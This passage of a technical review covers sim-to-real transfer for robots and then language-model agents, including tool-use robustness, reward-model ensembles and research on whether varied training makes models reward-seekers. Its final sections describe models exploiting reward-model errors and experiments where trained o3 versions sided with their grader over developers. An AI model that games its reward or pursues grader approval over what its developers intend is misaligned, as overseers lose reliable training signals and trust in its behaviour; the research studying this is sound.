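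At that rate, a monitor makes 180,000 checks an hour. If it raised an alarm whenever a normally distributed error exceeded three standard deviations, it would produce nearly 500 false alarms an hour. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and teach operators to ignore the monitor. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a sudden change in action is not necessarily a failure, because policies that generate several different valid movements may change their actions sharply from one step to the next.

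A high alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes gradual drift harder to detect. Suppose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the threshold is 0.15 m, and a worn motor shifts every error by 0.02 m. The probability of an alarm at each check rises only from 0.27% to 0.50%. Averaging the last 100 errors would make the shift clear, because it would be four times the standard deviation of the average, but collecting those errors takes two seconds at 50 checks per second. If the monitor also keeps updating its baseline from recent data, the baseline may come to include the worn motor's errors.

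Detection can also happen before deployment and lead to more training. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, use an ensemble of networks that estimate future reward. The networks are trained to be accurate on data from familiar simulations and to disagree on data from more heavily randomised ones. The method then measures their disagreement on a few recordings of the real robot running a safe default policy. If the disagreement is above a threshold, the researchers widen the randomisation, continue training in simulation and test again.

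The test for the four-legged ANYmal D used ten such recordings. A policy trained with the body's mass varied by up to 1 kg either way failed. It passed after further training with variations of up to 3 kg, and the robot then completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, including with a 3 kg load. Those trials used only the version that passed, so they do not show whether the rejected version would have failed on the robot. In a simulated task, however, disagreement fell as performance in the target environment improved.

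Ten old recordings cannot show that a motor has since worn out. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs representative data and suggest collecting more during operation. The method also varies only one parameter at a time.

### Fallbacks for a moving robot

Stopping, the obvious fallback, can be dangerous for a robot in motion. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a walking robot that freezes on one leg may fall too. Even a wheeled robot needs room to stop. At 2 m/s, with braking at 4 m/s², it travels 0.5 m while braking, plus 0.4 m if the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react. On a slippery floor where it can brake at only 1 m/s², the braking distance alone is 2 m. The unfamiliar condition that triggers the alarm may therefore also make the fallback fail. As in the theory of randomisation, some mistakes are irreversible, so the monitor has to raise the alarm while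 a safe manoeuvre is still possible.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes a system that continuously calculates which states a robot could reach in the near future and hands control to a safety controller if any of them is dangerous. This gives a guarantee over that short period, but the calculation needs a model of the robot's motion. If the model overestimates grip, the handover comes too late.

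The safest destination may also depend on things that a model of motion does not represent. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a burning roof, where a drone should not make an emergency landing. Its method, FORTRESS, prepares possible fallback destinations in advance. When a monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS plans a path that the robot can physically follow to one of these destinations while avoiding hazards such as a person on a ladder. The method relies on the monitor to raise the alarm in time.

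## Real robots and effects the simulator leaves out

Randomised training ranges, safety margins and fallback plans all depend on a model of the robot and its surroundings, but real robots regularly encounter effects that none of their designers' models include.

### Effects with no parameter

Randomisation can cover an error directly only if the simulator has a parameter for it. *AirDreamer* (2026), a method for drone navigation, randomises the drone's mass, inertia, maximum thrust and rotor response, all of which are ordinary simulator settings. Aljalbout and colleagues also list many effects that simulators usually simplify or omit:

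| Source of error | Usual parameters | Often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Mass, inertia, joint damping | Parts that bend or vibrate, play in the gears, wear |
| Contact | Friction | Materials that deform under pressure, friction that changes with sliding speed |
| Motors | Strength, controller settings | Heat, hidden filters in the manufacturer's firmware, protective limits |
| Battery | Usually none | Voltage that drops under load and with age |
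| Sensors | Noise level | Errors that persist over time or depend on the scene |
| Communication | Delay | Lost messages, automatic slowdowns after a lost connection |

Engineers can often add a known effect to the simulator, but firmware filters are harder to add because manufacturers usually restrict access to them.

Widening a range changes the size of an effect that the simulator already has, but not when the effect occurs or what it depends on. For example, a battery's voltage drops most when the motors work hardest, so a robot might have full motor strength while walking but only 70% when it jumps. A simulator that draws motor strength once per episode can produce a robot that is always strong or always weak, but not one that weakens during a jump. A policy that can jump with weak motors may still cope. A policy with memory could do worse, because it may estimate from normal walking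 that the motors are strong and then attempt a jump that the battery can't power.

### Noise as a substitute

Random noise can substitute for an effect the simulator leaves out if it disturbs the robot in a similar way. *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields* (2025) adds noise and a varying delay to a simulated drone's commands to represent imperfect motors. The designer doesn't have to model each cause, as long as the policy learns to correct the resulting deviations.

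The timing and direction of a disturbance matter as well as its size. Noise resampled at every step is equally likely to push a foot in any direction, while glue always resists the foot as it lifts. Training with such noise teaches a robot to recover from small random errors, but not to pull its feet free. An adversary that applies forces to the feet could produce a pull like that of glue, if the designer allows strong enough forces.

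Varying the ordinary parameters is sometimes enough to cover effects the simulator leaves out. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) tested each drone-racing policy in three real flights, starting with a full battery and ending with a nearly empty one. Without randomisation, the drone missed the gates. Its reward was highest with 10% randomisation. With 30%, the reward was lower, although the gap between simulated and real rewards was smaller. Moderate randomisation apparently made the policy tolerant enough to cope with a draining battery, though the flights did not isolate the battery's effect.

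### The sticky floor

Suppose the robot with three gaits meets a sticky floor, which was not in any simulator or dataset. A foot that rests on it for long gets stuck, while a quick step mostly pulls free:

| Gait | Grippy floor | Slippery floor | Sticky floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −10 | 6 |
| Medium | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 | −8 |

Robust optimisation over the two known floors selects the slow gait because it guarantees a return of 5. On the sticky floor, this gait is the worst of the three.

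An uncertainty penalty with a weight of 1 leads to the same choice. The models of the two known floors predict the same return for the slow gait, so the penalty subtracts nothing. Their predictions differ most for the fast gait, which does best on the sticky floor. The difference between the predictions measures how much a gait's return depends on slipperiness, so it can't show how stickiness will affect the gait.

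Domain randomisation with 10% slippery floors selects the fast gait and earns 6, but only by luck. A robot that adapts by counting slips would also be lucky, because it would mistake the sticky floor for a grippy one, just as it mistakes the carpet for a grippy floor.

If the designer adds the sticky floor to the uncertainty set, the worst-case returns of the fast, medium and slow gaits become −10, 1 and −8. Robust optimisation then selects the medium gait, which has a positive return on all three floors. However, the designer has to find out that sticky floors exist before adding one to the set.

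Recordings from the real robot can reveal a missing effect. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a test that replays the recorded actions in the simulator and measures how far the simulated states drift from the real ones:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\big\|^2$$

If this error stays large for every plausible parameter setting, the simulator probably leaves out some effect. The test covers only the conditions in the recordings, so data from hard floors would not reveal the problem with sticky floors.

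### Learning how the motors behave

Engineers can use real data to correct the simulator instead of making a policy tolerate the simulator's errors. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 32 kg. Ordinary equations describe its rigid legs well, but each joint has a motor, gears, a spring and several layers of control software, which together are very difficult to model.

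The simulator kept the equations for the body but used a small neural network to model the joints. The network predicts each joint's torque from the joint's velocity and the difference between its commanded and actual positions, both now and at two moments in the last 0.02 seconds. It was trained on less than four minutes of stepping movements, during which people also pushed the robot by hand. Recording 12 joints 400 times a second gave more than a million samples.

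On held-out data, the network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor that carries out every command instantly. On data from the trained walking policies, the error was 0.97 for the network and 5.74 for the ideal motor.

Hwangbo and colleagues trained walking policies with a learned, an ideal and a hand-built motor model. The training procedures were otherwise identical and included randomised body properties and sensor noise. With the learned model, the robot walked for five minutes without a failure. With the ideal model, it fell before completing a step. It also fell with the hand-built model, which included several delays and had taken more than a week to tune. Randomising the body therefore did not make up for a wrong motor model. The experiment does not show whether randomising the motors' delays and responses would have been enough.

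Another policy trained with the learned model ran at 1.5 m/s, beating the robot's previous record of 1.2 m/s. The policies kept working for more than three months, despite changes that included a replacement drive with a spring three times as stiff. Randomisation and correction complemented each other here because the network represented the motors' typical behaviour and the policies tolerated some departure from it.

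The method requires torque measurements, which many robots can't provide. It also assumes that the joints' motors work independently, which might not be true of hydraulic joints that share a pressure supply.

### Residual models

A residual model keeps the existing simulator and learns only what it gets wrong. One version corrects the predicted next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + g_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

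Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's prediction and $g_\theta$ is a neural network trained on the difference between simulated and real movements. A residual model can also correct forces. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a drone model in which a network adds the forces and torques that the aerodynamic equations do not account for at high speed.

Such errors matter in drone racing because the aircraft fly at their physical limits. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) combined training in simulation with data collected in the physical world. The resulting system, Swift, raced against three human champions and won several races against each. These wins show that the whole system was good enough for top-level competition, but they don't show how much the real data contributed compared with the rest of the training.

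Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, corrected the actions instead of the predicted states. They wanted a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to imitate athletic human movements such as kicks and jumps. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a policy in simulation with ordinary domain randomisation.
2. Run it on the real robot and record the movements with a motion-capture system.
3. Train a second network, $\pi^{\Delta}$, to adjust the recorded actions so that the simulated robot moves like the real one.
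4. Build these adjustments into the simulator, continue training the original policy there, and then use that policy on the robot without the second network.

The corrected simulator is

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, the second network learns to weaken the leg commands. The simulated robot then fails to jump, as the real one does, and the policy can learn to compensate.

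Gao and colleagues first tested this between two simulators, with one playing the part of reality. The table gives the average position error of the robot's body, first when replaying recorded actions for one second and then when a policy performed the hardest movements:

| Correction | Replay error | Error of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 mm | 175 mm |
| Fitted masses, centre of mass and controller settings | 76.5 mm | 186 mm |
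| Network that corrects predicted states | 50.2 mm | 190 mm |
| Network that corrects actions | 36.9 mm | 129 mm |

Fitting the simulator's parameters barely reduced the replay error, which suggests that the two simulators differed in ways those parameters could not represent. Correcting the predicted states made replays more accurate but produced the worst policy. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with errors that grow over time. A correction can therefore match the recordings well and still be inaccurate for a policy whose movements differ from them.

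They also tested whether adding random noise to the actions would work as well as the learned correction. Moderate noise helped, but its lowest error was 150 mm in the paper's text and 173 mm in a caption, compared with 126 mm for the learned correction. The learned corrections were largest at the ankles and knees and differed between the left and right sides. Noise of equal strength at every joint cannot reproduce this pattern, though noise matched to each joint might have come closer.

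On the real robot, the error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a celebration pose that was not in the correction's training data. The uncorrected policies had already trained with randomisation, so these reductions of 18% and 30% were in addition to any gains from randomisation. More data might produce larger reductions. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recordings, but the movements overheated the motors and two robots broke. Gao and colleagues therefore made 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints.

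### Avoiding what the simulator gets wrong

If data are too dangerous to collect, a designer can restrict the robot to movements that the simulator predicts well. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) trained two policies for a cart with a hinged pole, one to balance the pole and one to swing it up from hanging. The balancing policy worked on the real cart without any randomisation. The swing-up policy also worked in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor between −10 and 10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds. The cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke after about two seconds.

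The simulator modelled neither wheel slip nor breakage, so training didn't discourage these sudden reversals. Xu and Tran added a filter to smooth the commands, and randomisation over a gradually widening range. In every experiment, the new policy swung the pole high enough for the balancing policy to take over. Smoothing made wheel slip less likely, though the simulator still didn't model it.

### Training on observed failures

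Sometimes the simulator includes the relevant mechanism, but the training data contain few examples of it. A failure then indicates which data to generate next. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a robot that plans household tasks with a learned model of what its actions do. In one failure, the model did not predict that moving a cup would also move the capsules inside it.

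After a failure, the method rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the action. If the simulated outcome matches the real one, the learned model was wrong and the simulator can provide data to correct it. The method then generates 20 simulated scenes with similar relations between the objects, chooses actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain, and retrains the model on the resulting data.

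In simulated tests of a table-tidying task, the success rates were:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original 40,000 examples | 11% |
| 2,000 further general examples | 16% |
| Randomised scenes based on the failure, with a fixed action | 48% |
| Scenes and actions chosen by Fail2Progress | 86% |

Targeting the failure helped far more than adding general data. The gap between 48% and 86% is harder to interpret because the randomised version did not vary the actions, which may explain some of the difference. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in about 80% of trials, with ten trials for each number of objects.

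If the simulated and real outcomes differ, the method classifies the failure as a simulator error and does not learn from it. It would do this with a sticky floor, because the slow gait would cross the simulated floor without difficulty. The designer would learn that the simulator had left something out, but only after the robot got stuck.

### Walking and handling objects in 2026

Training in simulation has so far worked better for walking than for handling objects. A walking robot mostly touches the ground, its feet have a known shape, and a step that lands a centimetre off usually does no harm. A robot hand deals with objects whose shape, weight and friction may be unknown, and a millimetre's error can jam a peg in its hole. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simplified contact models can produce false forces and unstable grasps, which are especially harmful in such tasks.

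The published results fit this explanation. Four-legged robots running policies trained in simulation have walked on oily plastic, sand and mud. In the large 2026 study of tabletop tasks by Jin and colleagues, the best policy trained in simulation succeeded in 43% of real trials. The comparison is inexact because the tabletop robot also had to interpret camera images and written instructions. The broken humanoids also show that some legged movement remains unsolved.

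Companies report more success, but these are accounts of their own products and count for less than published trials. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ten humanoids that walk with the same simulation-trained network and no individual tuning. The network was trained with randomisation, and the robots also use torque feedback about a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the simulated motors. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) reports policies that learned complex manipulation with no real-world training data and then ran for hours on physical robots. The simulations come from recordings of real tasks, including demonstrations, so the process as a whole still uses real data.

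In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder also expects the winning approach to be reinforcement learning in simulators built from real data. According to the essay, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can already control robots on basic tasks without further training, but robot models in general still have reliability problems.

### What hardware tests can establish

If simulation is to replace some of the testing on real robots, it has to predict which policies will do better there. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend measuring this with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. For a group of policies with simulated scores $x$ and real scores $y$, it is

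$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$ is the covariance, a measure of how far the two scores rise and fall together, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations. A value near 1 means that policies with higher simulated scores also tend to have higher real ones, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores say little about the real ones.

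The coefficient doesn't measure the size of the performance gap. If every policy's success rate is 30 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, the coefficient is exactly 1. Such a simulator is useful for choosing between policies but not for deciding whether any of them is good enough to deploy.

With only a few policies, the coefficient can also depend heavily on one of them. For the five policies that OpenAI ran on its robot hand in 2019, the coefficient is 0.76, but it falls to 0.33 without the best policy.

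Scores on real robots are uncertain because hardware trials are slow and can damage the robot, so few are run. If a robot succeeds in 9 of 10 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the interval is 82% to 95%. ANYmal got up from all nine fallen positions in which Hwangbo and colleagues placed it, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 66%.

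Comparing methods is even harder. If one policy succeeds in 9 of 10 trials and another in 6 of 10, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 90% and 80%, researchers need about 200 trials of each policy.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and represent the conditions the robot will face. A designer learns little about other floors from ten crossings of one laboratory floor. If 1% of real floors are sticky, there is a 90% chance that ten randomly chosen floors include no sticky ones, and the designer would have to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one.

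## The same strategies in language-model agents

A tool-using language model reads a request and a list of available tools, then writes a call that other software carries out, such as a search of a customer database. Developers usually train and test these agents on well-written requests, with tools that always respond. After release, users make typos, servers time out, and two tools may share a name.

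Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, treat this difference as a reality gap and sort its causes by the parts of a partially observable MDP. The hidden state includes what the user wants and whether each service is working. Their benchmark starts from 199 tasks and alters them in 22 ways, each based on a fault reported in real agent software or on a published study:

| What changes | Alterations | Example |
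|---|---|---|
| Observations | 4 | Typos in the request, or a reworded tool description |
| Available actions | 6 | A second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters |
| Information about rewards | 6 | A wrong tool whose name suggests that it is fast or cheap |
| Transitions | 6 | A timeout or an error message after the first call |

Typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in all 21 models tested. Rival tools typically lowered it by 10 to 20 points, failed calls by about 30 and misleading information by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen3, an open model, scored 67% on clean tasks with 8 billion parameters and 75% with 32 billion, but the drop after a failed call also grew, from 29 to 38 points. All the models tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may be more robust.

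### Randomised training for tool use

Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomisation to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. They kept an existing training recipe, which rewards the model for naming the right tool and filling in the right parameters, and changed only the data. In one version, they replaced every clean example with one that had an alteration drawn from 16 types. In another, they replaced about half. They left out failed calls because these happen while the agent is running, so a fixed set of examples cannot reproduce them.

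| | Clean training | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 63.8% | 65.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy on altered tasks | 40.4% | 46.1% | 46.3% |
| Drop from altered observations (points) | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Drop from rival tools | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| Drop from misleading information | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Drop from failed calls, absent from training | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

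Randomisation did not measurably reduce performance on clean tasks, and training only on altered examples reduced the drop from misleading information by about a quarter. That training did not reduce the drop from rival tools, although six of the 16 alterations involved such tools. Zhou and colleagues suspect that such a small model cannot tell the tools apart, whatever its training data.

The agent improved at handling failed calls without practising on them. After clean training, it failed 808 of 1,194 such tests, giving up without a second call in 380 of them. After fully randomised training, it failed 702 and gave up in about 240. Zhou and colleagues conclude that randomisation made the agent more persistent. However, part of the gain restored an ability that clean training had weakened. The original model passed 37% of these tests before any reinforcement learning on tool use, compared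 with 32% after clean training and 41% after randomised training.

The benchmark also rewards persistence. An agent gets full credit for making the correct call after an error, even if the error was a rejected password, which in practice would usually recur until someone fixed it.

Another test measured how well robustness transfers between kinds of alteration. Training only on altered observations and rival tools raised accuracy under misleading information from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%, so training without misleading information gave a little over a third of the benefit.

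These results come from one small model on tasks with a single request. The reported error margins account for the limited number of test tasks, but not for variation between training runs. In longer conversations, an agent could ask the user for clarification, but its mistakes could also build up.

### Pessimism about rewards

Software can check whether a tool call is correct, but it can't easily judge the quality of an essay or a piece of advice. When quality is hard to check, developers often train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. In reward hacking, the language model raises this score by exploiting the reward model's errors, much as a robot's policy can exploit errors in a learned model of its environment.

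An ensemble allows a similar remedy to the uncertainty penalty. Several reward models score each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the designer subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the average:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \bar{r}(x,y) - \lambda\,\hat{u}(x,y)$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average score and $\hat{u}$ the standard deviation. Suppose three reward models score one answer 9, 6 and 3, and all score another answer 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6 against 5. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty lowers its score to about 3.6, so training favours the second answer. But if all three models overrate long answers by the same amount, the penalty doesn't correct the error, because it doesn't change the standard deviation.

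In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking compared with single reward models. Ensembles whose members were separately pretrained on large amounts of text helped more than those whose members differed only in their later fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because the members shared some errors and the language model learned to exploit them.

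Another cautious strategy is to keep the language model close to an earlier version of itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. A coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly DPO keeps the model near a reference version. A designer might expect a high $\beta$ to make later training safer, because that training would start from more familiar behaviour.

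Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model offline with three values of $\beta$, then trained each version further online on school mathematics problems to raise the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. They measured the reward models' disagreement but did not subtract it from the score. Their measure of damage adds up how far the relative change in the reward models' score exceeds the relative change in accuracy. It was 31 at the lowest $\beta$, 43 at the middle value and 146 at the highest.

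Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high $\beta$ narrows the range of answers the model gives, and that these answers then fall where the reward models have seen few examples and disagree, which online training exploits.

Most of the paper's measurements do not fit this explanation. Before online training, the entropy of the model's output was almost the same for all three versions. The most cautious version's answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the least cautious version's. Disagreement did increase with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09. The theory is also inconsistent, because the paper states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises but its appendix derives the reverse.

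The damage measure divides each quantity by its starting value and excludes periods when accuracy is ahead. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, accuracy was at one point ahead by about 3 million on this scale, probably because it started at zero, which makes any later correct answer count as an enormous improvement. That run's low damage score may therefore be weak evidence about reward hacking.

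In addition, $\beta$ set the strength of a penalty during online training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline caution. Three unrelated results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. Larger reward models, or ones trained on mathematics instead of general preferences, might behave differently. The study still raises the reasonable concern that a separately trained reward model may be inaccurate even when the policy stays close to a reference model.

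### Robust skill and the wrong goal

An agent may keep its skills in new conditions but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game where the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. The training levels had many layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin in new levels, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

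Varying the obstacles made the agent's skill robust but didn't show it which goal to pursue. Suppose the robot with three gaits has to reach a charger that stands by the far wall in every training building. With any given gait, a policy that heads for the charger and one that heads for the far wall have the same return on every floor. Their returns are therefore the same on average, in the worst case and over any worst fraction of cases, so neither randomising friction nor optimising for bad floors can distinguish them.

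If the charger is by the door in 2% of training buildings, and walking past it reduces the return by 10, the charger-seeking policy averages 0.2 more. The advantage is small, but it is now detectable in training. Langosco and colleagues found a similar effect in CoinRun. When they placed the coin at random in a small percentage of training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

### What varied training favours

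More variety in training may also favour an unwanted goal. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will score highly and does that, whether or not its developers would want it to.

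*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the spread of traits with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level $\bar{z}$ is

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is the level of the trait in a response, $w$ is the factor by which training scales that response's probability, and $\bar{w}$ is the average factor. Suppose 10% of responses have a trait and earn 0.8 on average, while the rest earn 0.5. If training scales probabilities in proportion to reward, the trait's share rises to about 15% in one step. The reward need not depend on the trait itself. In one of the paper's experiments, a trait was correlated with the quality of an action but did not appear in the reward function, and the equation closely matched its spread. A trait that no response shows cannot spread this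 way.

An argument from variety to reward-seeking needs several premises:

- Some strategies earn reward in only one environment, while others earn it in many.
- Success in one environment strengthens a general strategy everywhere, but strengthens a local habit only there.
- The model already uses the general strategy occasionally.
- Total training is fixed, so adding environments leaves less training for each.

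For example, suppose a model has 100 rounds of training, divided evenly among its environments. Each environment has its own local habit, which starts with a weight of 1. A general strategy shared by all the environments starts with a weight of 0.001. In each environment, the model uses whichever has the greater weight. Each round takes place in one environment and multiplies the weight of that environment's habit by 1.2 and the weight of the general strategy by 1.1. With one environment, the habit ends at about 80 million and the general strategy at 14. With ten environments, each habit gets only ten rounds and ends at 6, while the general strategy still ends at 14. The general strategy ends with the greater weight when there are seven or more environments.

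*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with its own toy model, reports a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it took to make it dominant, but enough variety could still do so. In the example above, making the general strategy ten times rarer raises the tipping point from 7 environments to 57.

Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several training pipelines and models. Whether reward-seeking prevails as a general strategy depends on which strategies the model already uses and how much reward each one earns, so accurately measuring how traits spread is not enough to show that it will.

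Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for reward-seeking directly. They used invented documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. The versions came from different stages of one training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, which Apollo Research takes as evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. The comparison varied the amount of training, not its variety, so it does not test the prediction about fixed computing power. The effect may also depend on the model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

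Strategies other than reward-seeking also work across environments. A commenter on *Physics of RL* notes that arithmetic generalises well too. Carefully doing what the user asked is also a general strategy, and in the example with 100 rounds it would gain as much from variety as reward-seeking if it earned the same reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking motives are far from certain to arise, because aligned motives can also earn nearly the maximum reward. It mentions that inoculation prompting helps, which means telling the model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training.

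CoinRun suggests another reply, which is to vary training so that the intended goal and its proxy call for different behaviour. If a model has learned to write long answers because good answers in training were usually long, adding tasks where short answers earn more will penalise the habit. This works less well against reward-seeking. An agent that always runs right loses reward when the coin moves, but a reward-seeking model changes its behaviour to match whatever is rewarded. If the grader is accurate, the model earns as much as one that tries to help the user, and if the grader makes mistakes, it can earn more. Variation puts reward-seeking at a disadvantage only where the model wrongly predicts what the grader will reward.
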